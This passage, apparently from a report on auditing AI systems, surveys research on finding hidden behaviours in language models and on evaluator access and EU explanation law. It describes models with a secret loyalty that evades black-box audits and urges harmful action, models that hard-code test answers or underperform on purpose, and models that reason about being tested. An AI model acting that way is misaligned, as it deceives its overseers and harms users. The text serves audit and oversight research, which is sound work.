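While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check still failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations.

The investigator made little use of its tools. In two thirds of the attempts where it could continue plain text without a helper, it never did. When it could supply the start of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. A helper removes this problem by trying many prompts automatically.

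A tool can also make the investigator miss something it would otherwise have found. Steering towards honesty often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed up these confessions. When it had Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them. With these reports, it found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 with chat alone. But for a behaviour that involved withholding information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37.

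Finally, the investigator may see the right evidence and not understand it. One model wrote code that returned a test's expected answers instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder's output included a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also misread black-box evidence: Petri's reports described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

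This is the same as the difference between a faithful explanation and one that a person has understood. Improving a tool's accuracy won't help if the investigator can't turn its output into a hypothesis. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, so the gap is probably a different size for current auditors.

Researchers disagree about how strongly AuditBench counts against using internals in audits. Some think it counts heavily, because the concealment training targeted questioning and so should have given white-box tools an advantage, yet they did no better than black-box ones. Others think the result mostly counts against current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of the possible ways to read a network. An assessor choosing tools today should give more weight to the pessimistic view, because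 methods that don't exist yet can't help with a current audit, but the result is much less decisive for someone deciding whether to fund new methods.

### A narrow loyalty

Queries were much less effective on a narrower trait. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to serve a particular politician's interests. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action in about 70% of test conversations. They did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user expressed no such views.

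The researchers then tried five black-box techniques at several levels of prior knowledge. None detected the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, or that they can have secret loyalties. Telling the auditor which circumstances brought out the loyalty didn't help either. The auditor saw 150 replies from each model at each of these levels. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the others still failed.

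Even an auditor given both the name and the circumstances could be misled. With that information, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three trained models, but it also got similar replies in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before any of this training. Comparing politicians gave clearer evidence. With the five simpler techniques, one trained model showed loyalty to the right politician in 18% of replies and to each of four others in 4% to 8%.

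Checking the training data worked better. A language model rated 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they were. Five of the seven conversations with the highest rating promoted the loyalty when 12.5% of the data did, and one of three when about 3% did. These numbers are tiny, but an auditor needs only one clear example to start asking about the politician. Lamerton and Roger warn that other research suggests harmful training data need not look harmful, in which case this check would fail.

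As in Anthropic's game, the people with the training data had direct access to the answer. The study compared query access with access to training data and tested no white-box methods, so it doesn't show whether the model's internals would have revealed the loyalty.

### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

Some newer methods don't require the auditor to find a prompt that brings out the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a reference model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Few of those prompts are likely to trigger a hidden behaviour, so the reference learns to match only the suspect's normal processing. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and calculate

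score of a prompt = Σ ‖h(reference) − h(suspect)‖

where h is the list of activations at one layer and the sum runs over all layers. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way that the reference did not learn.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. General questions about Harry Potter did not trigger the behaviour, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average on a variant of the score that compares only the directions of the activations. An auditor could therefore find prompts close to the trigger without already knowing it.

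The table shows how well the score placed relevant groups of prompts at the top of the list. A perfect ranking gets 1.

| Hidden behaviour | Score of the ranking | Average for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Eight planted behaviours with a trigger | 0.40 to 0.91 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor performance on tests | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship of sensitive Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
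| Censorship of sensitive Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The method did worst on the two models that researchers had not altered, especially DeepSeek. Some of the other results probably make the method look better than it is, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The perfect score for cheating is based on only one relevant group of prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

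Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look at how easily a model learns a behaviour. They fine-tune it on a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour but allow only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some circumstances should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure this by

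recovered share = score after limited fine-tuning / score after full fine-tuning

where the score is a language model's rating of how strongly the behaviour appears. If limited fine-tuning brings the rating to 48 and full fine-tuning brings it to 80, the recovered share is 0.6.

The researchers first trained five models with hidden behaviours and five matching models without them. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompting, but they could using limited fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on examples that were only related to the hidden behaviours also let them distinguish seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. They had chosen these seven because their behaviours showed up clearly, so subtler behaviours may be harder to detect.

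They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

This is some of the best evidence that access beyond queries can reveal a natural behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. An auditor still has to suspect the behaviour and supply examples of it, and a positive result doesn't show when the behaviour occurs. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method gives false alarms or misses a real behaviour. Neither this study nor the one by Haselhorst and colleagues compared the new method with the best black-box tools using auditors who worked under the same conditions.

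### Flaws in scoring models

Queries reveal much more about small scoring models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested this on models that predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about a patient. They trained eight models on data from a real trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age or blood pressure. The rest made a model underestimate the risk for a group of patients, so that a patient with a true risk of 50% would get a prediction of about 27%.

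GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by sending it invented patients. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, missing only the weakest of the reversals, and listed the flaw first in 68 of those 69. However, the instructions had named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written to find them caught all 24 flaws.

The auditor also produced many false or trivial alarms. It reported 1,132 problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed a test set in advance. Most of the reports that failed described something real but small. The auditor listed more problems per audit for clean models than for flawed ones (17.3 against 10.0 on average), partly because some kinds of model naturally change their predictions in small steps. A reader could not have used the length of the list to tell whether a model was flawed.

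Access to the weights added very little. The auditor had to write a formula that imitated each model, and it did this for two neural networks with and without the weights. Its formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them. This makes sense for small models with 25 inputs, since an assessor can also recover Scorer A's formula from a few of its scores. But both networks were clean, so the comparison does not test whether weights help an auditor find a flaw.

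### Planted traits and natural ones

Most of these experiments use planted traits, which may be easier to find in a network's internals than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took tools that had succeeded in auditing games and tested them on behaviours nobody had planted. They collected unexpected replies to a wide range of prompts, mostly from real users, then edited the prompts to find what had caused each reply.

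In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function that picks random numbers. For the inputs 10 and 2, it said the results would run from 2 to 9, when they run from 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic did not support. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

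The researchers then asked a second language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw either the conversation alone or the conversation with access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a verbaliser. None of these tools improved its predictions, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor.

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted traits stand out because they add something to the activations that doesn't belong there. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. For behaviours that weren't planted, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The verbaliser's descriptions stated a cause and its effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed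 a behaviour.

The researchers also re-examined four published cases in which a verbaliser had suggested why a model behaved oddly, such as Claude replying in Russian to English prompts. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. They wrote those descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, the result weakens the cases as evidence that explaining the behaviour required access to the model's internals.

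The tools in the experiment could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the test itself. The experiment therefore didn't test activation patching or steering, which provide stronger evidence about causes. It also included only behaviours that an assessor can explain by editing a prompt, without access to the internals. The tools might still help with questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced its reply, but researchers can't easily check the answers.

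Assessors in auditing games also know to look in the model, because the fault is always there. When investigators examined the financial assistant, the fault could just as well have been in a stored document or the policy checks.

To test whether assessors understand a whole workflow, researchers would have to plant faults in different parts of a system and ask the assessors which part had failed. They could give some teams the logs and documents, others the model's internals, and others both. Some teams should also receive a system with no planted fault, since GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean stroke models.

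## What outside assessors are shown and what the law requires

Researchers who run an auditing game decide what each team may see. Outside assessors of the leading AI models mostly see what the developer decides to show them. People turned down by an automated system have firmer legal rights to an explanation than these assessors do, at least in the European Union, but they need a different kind of explanation.

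### The usual access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's chain of thought. Developers give them little technical information, much of which they can't verify, and only days to do the work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessor publishes.

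Two evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, illustrate what such access allows. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so METR could not use the tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

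METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September. It could query the model for ten business days and see its reasoning, but it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and what METR already knew about earlier models. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. An assessment like this gives the public an independent interpretation of what are mostly the company's own measurements.

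### Two scales for something better

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each of these three phrases.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
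|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

On this reading, a company could sometimes satisfy the Code by letting evaluators send queries while telling them very little. Charnock and colleagues expect that the standards may change.

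Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

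An assessment can rank high on the access scale and low on the assurance scale. For example, an assessor could have white-box access to a model's weights but still have to take the company's word that these were the weights in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so they want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding if any of them stops being true.

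### An argument about misalignment

METR has also reviewed the documents in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed staff. For its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

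Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the models the company had in mid-July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. As part of its argument, the report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that they are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

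The claim about undiscovered misalignment rests on four things: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how the current models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. Only the last comes from examining the finished models. An assessor who had the weights but no development records would have to take the other three on trust.

In October, METR published its verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

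Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore much less reassuring about future models, because limited ability becomes a weaker argument for safety with each new generation. Good evidence about a model's aims might remain useful as it became more capable.

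Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Like a probe that finds nothing, a reassuring report is weak evidence if the methods behind it would probably have missed the problem.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have trusted the safeguards too much. Analyzing activations could not have corrected this mistake, because it concerned how the company monitors its models rather than what the models compute. Documents also couldn't settle whether the models were misaligned. An assessor would need to test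 the models to find out, and some models reason about whether they are being tested.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR has sometimes agreed with a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

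In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same topic in the August report. This time it had much deeper access, including the private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

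*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report, which differed in how sure they sounded. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was compatible with all this, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

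METR also published its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it could not discuss. METR and Anthropic's researchers had seen the evidence but remained quite uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

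An earlier pilot assessment, which covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, went more smoothly in this respect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and lets readers know whether the published reasoning is the real reasoning, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

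In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that their access is roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data and details of model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

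These terms look closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. They are also stricter on Anthropic than the terms of the November assessment, which let it redact anything that wasn't already public. But the arrangement exists because Anthropic agreed to it, and an assessor who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to use all the freedom the terms allow.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives such evidence to evaluators and not to everyone. Some of it could help malicious users, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, sees a problem with relying on evaluators' private judgement. Companies don't make structured safety claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, she points out, and there are no settled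 methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can work in private because accounting rules are public and well tested, whereas METR has to work out the rules as it goes. Other researchers can't criticise METR's reasoning when most of the key evidence is blacked out. For now, publishing more of the evidence would probably improve these assessments as much as deeper access would.

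### What a refused customer must be told

European law takes a different approach to people affected by automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to do.

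The CJEU ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

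The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible, and a bare formula may meet only the first condition. Suppose Scorer A refuses a loan to someone in income band 5 with three missed payments. The bank could say that it considered only income and missed payments, that income counted in the applicant's favour and missed payments against, and that it would have approved the loan with one fewer missed payment. This explanation is true and easy to follow. It also lets the applicant dispute the number of missed payments if one of the three was not missed.

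A bank that used Scorer B could not truthfully give this explanation, because Scorer B uses postcode and ignores income. It might instead mention only the missed payment, which would be true but incomplete. If the applicant was in postcode band 5, one fewer missed payment would have changed Scorer B's decision too. But by concealing its use of the postcode, the bank would have failed to say which data it had used.

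A bank could also misinform applicants by accident. If it based its letters on conditional Shapley values, it might tell people that it had used their postcode when its formula ignored postcodes.

If the bank uses a neural network, the principles "actually applied" are much harder to describe, and the press release doesn't specify how accurate the description must be. Lenders therefore have another reason to prefer a readable model when it performs as well.

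An applicant usually can't tell whether an explanation is false, since a provider can always invent an acceptable reason for a single decision. The Court's treatment of trade secrets partly remedies this. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. National law may not automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority could compare the formula with the explanation and discover the postcode, even if the applicant never sees the formula.

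### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the human oversight it needs.

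Article 86 lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies even when a person, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions are aimed at those made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

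Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and the Council both supported 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as credit scoring. The postponement concerns the chapter containing Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the right it grants depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, so it may be hard to use before those rules apply.

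General-purpose models have separate rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, and the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 92 could allow white-box analysis, but it doesn't list activations, gradients or weights, so a provider might dispute how much access it must give.

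Applicants, loan officers and regulators all need explanations, but for different decisions.

| Person | What they need to know | Evidence that would help | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Which of their data counted, how, and what would have changed the result | A short explanation they can follow and challenge | GDPR, Article 86 |
| Loan officer using the system | When the score is likely to be wrong | Error rates, known limitations and examples of failures | Article 13 |
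| Regulator of lenders | Whether the explanations are true and the system is lawful for everyone | Queries, records of decisions, development documents and sometimes the formula | GDPR powers and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems |
| Regulator of general-purpose models | Whether the provider complies and how large the systemic risks are | Documents, tests and possibly internals | Articles 91 and 92 |

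Giving everyone the fullest explanation wouldn't meet these needs. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's weights were sometimes worse at noticing an absurd price. Likewise, a warning that the bank's form sometimes counts a missed payment twice might help a loan officer more than a full explanation would. An applicant has little use for an average error rate. A regulator could read a thousand accurate refusal letters and still not notice that the bank refuses one group unusually often.

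### Proving a fact about a secret formula

A company may be willing to prove something about its model but not to show the model to anyone. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Many are interactive, meaning the checker sends random challenges that the other party can reliably answer only if the statement is true.

Suppose Scorer A's bank wants to prove that its formula ignores postcode without disclosing its other weights. Written with all three inputs, the formula has weights of 2 for income, 0 for postcode and −3 for missed payments. The bank first publishes a *commitment* to each weight, which works like a sealed envelope. One common kind is

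C = gʷ × hʳ

where w is the weight, r is a random number the bank keeps secret, and g and h are public. The calculation uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from a result to the exponent. The random r hides the weight, and the bank can't later pretend that the envelope held a different one, because nobody knows which power of g equals h.

If the postcode weight is 0, then gʷ = 1 and the commitment is just C = hʳ. The bank proves that it knows such an r as follows:

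1. The bank picks another random number k and sends A = hᵏ.
2. The regulator replies with a random whole number c between 1 and a million.
3. The bank sends back s = k + c × r, and the regulator checks that hˢ = A × Cᶜ.

An honest bank always passes, because hᵏ⁺ᶜʳ = hᵏ × (hʳ)ᶜ. If the postcode weight were not 0, the bank could prepare an answer to at most one value of c, so it would have about a one in a million chance of passing. The regulator can't work out r from s, because k masks it, and learns nothing about the weights for income and missed payments.

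The bank can also prove that individual decisions were correct. For an applicant in income band 5 and postcode band 4 with two missed payments, anyone can raise the three commitments to the powers 5, 4 and 2 and multiply the results to get a commitment to the applicant's score, 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. The bank can then prove that approval was correct by using another zero-knowledge proof to show that the score is at least 4, without revealing the score itself.

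Proofs about neural networks have to cover a great deal of arithmetic, including nonlinear steps that are harder to prove than weighted sums. Random challenges can greatly reduce the computation needed for checking. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers ordinarily takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer, someone can instead multiply both sides by the same random list of zeros and ones, which takes about three million. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so 20 such checks, using about 60 million multiplications, reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in a million. In this simple form the checker sees the tables, so keeping a model secret also requires commitments. Producing the proof can still take a lot of computation, and Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools of this kind probably have to become more efficient on large computations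 before anyone can rely on them at scale.

Proofs also don't remove the need for random sampling, and the bank has to prove its answer to every test application. But the regulator then knows that the committed model produced every answer. If the bank attaches similar proofs to its real decisions, it can't secretly use one model for the test and another for customers.

But the committed model could contain a detector for test applications, like the one Slack and colleagues built. Every proof would still be valid, because the bank did run the model it committed to. The regulator would have to prove something about the model's structure, as with the postcode weight, or make the test applications indistinguishable from real ones.

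Even a valid proof about the structure leaves most questions about a decision unanswered. A refused applicant can't learn what to change from a proof that the postcode weight is 0, and the regulator can't learn from it why the penalty for a missed payment is 3. The proof also doesn't show that the bank entered the right number of missed payments, or that income isn't standing in for race. The CJEU would probably not accept the proof as an explanation to the applicant, who is entitled to one she can understand.

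A language model has no single postcode weight that could be proved equal to zero, and it might infer where an applicant lives from the name of a school or an employer. A regulator would first have to turn "doesn't use postcode" into a precise statement, for example that changing only the postcode changes none of the decisions on 1,000 specified applications. The proof would then cover only those applications. Nobody yet knows how to turn a claim such as "this model has no undiscovered misalignment" into a precise statement.
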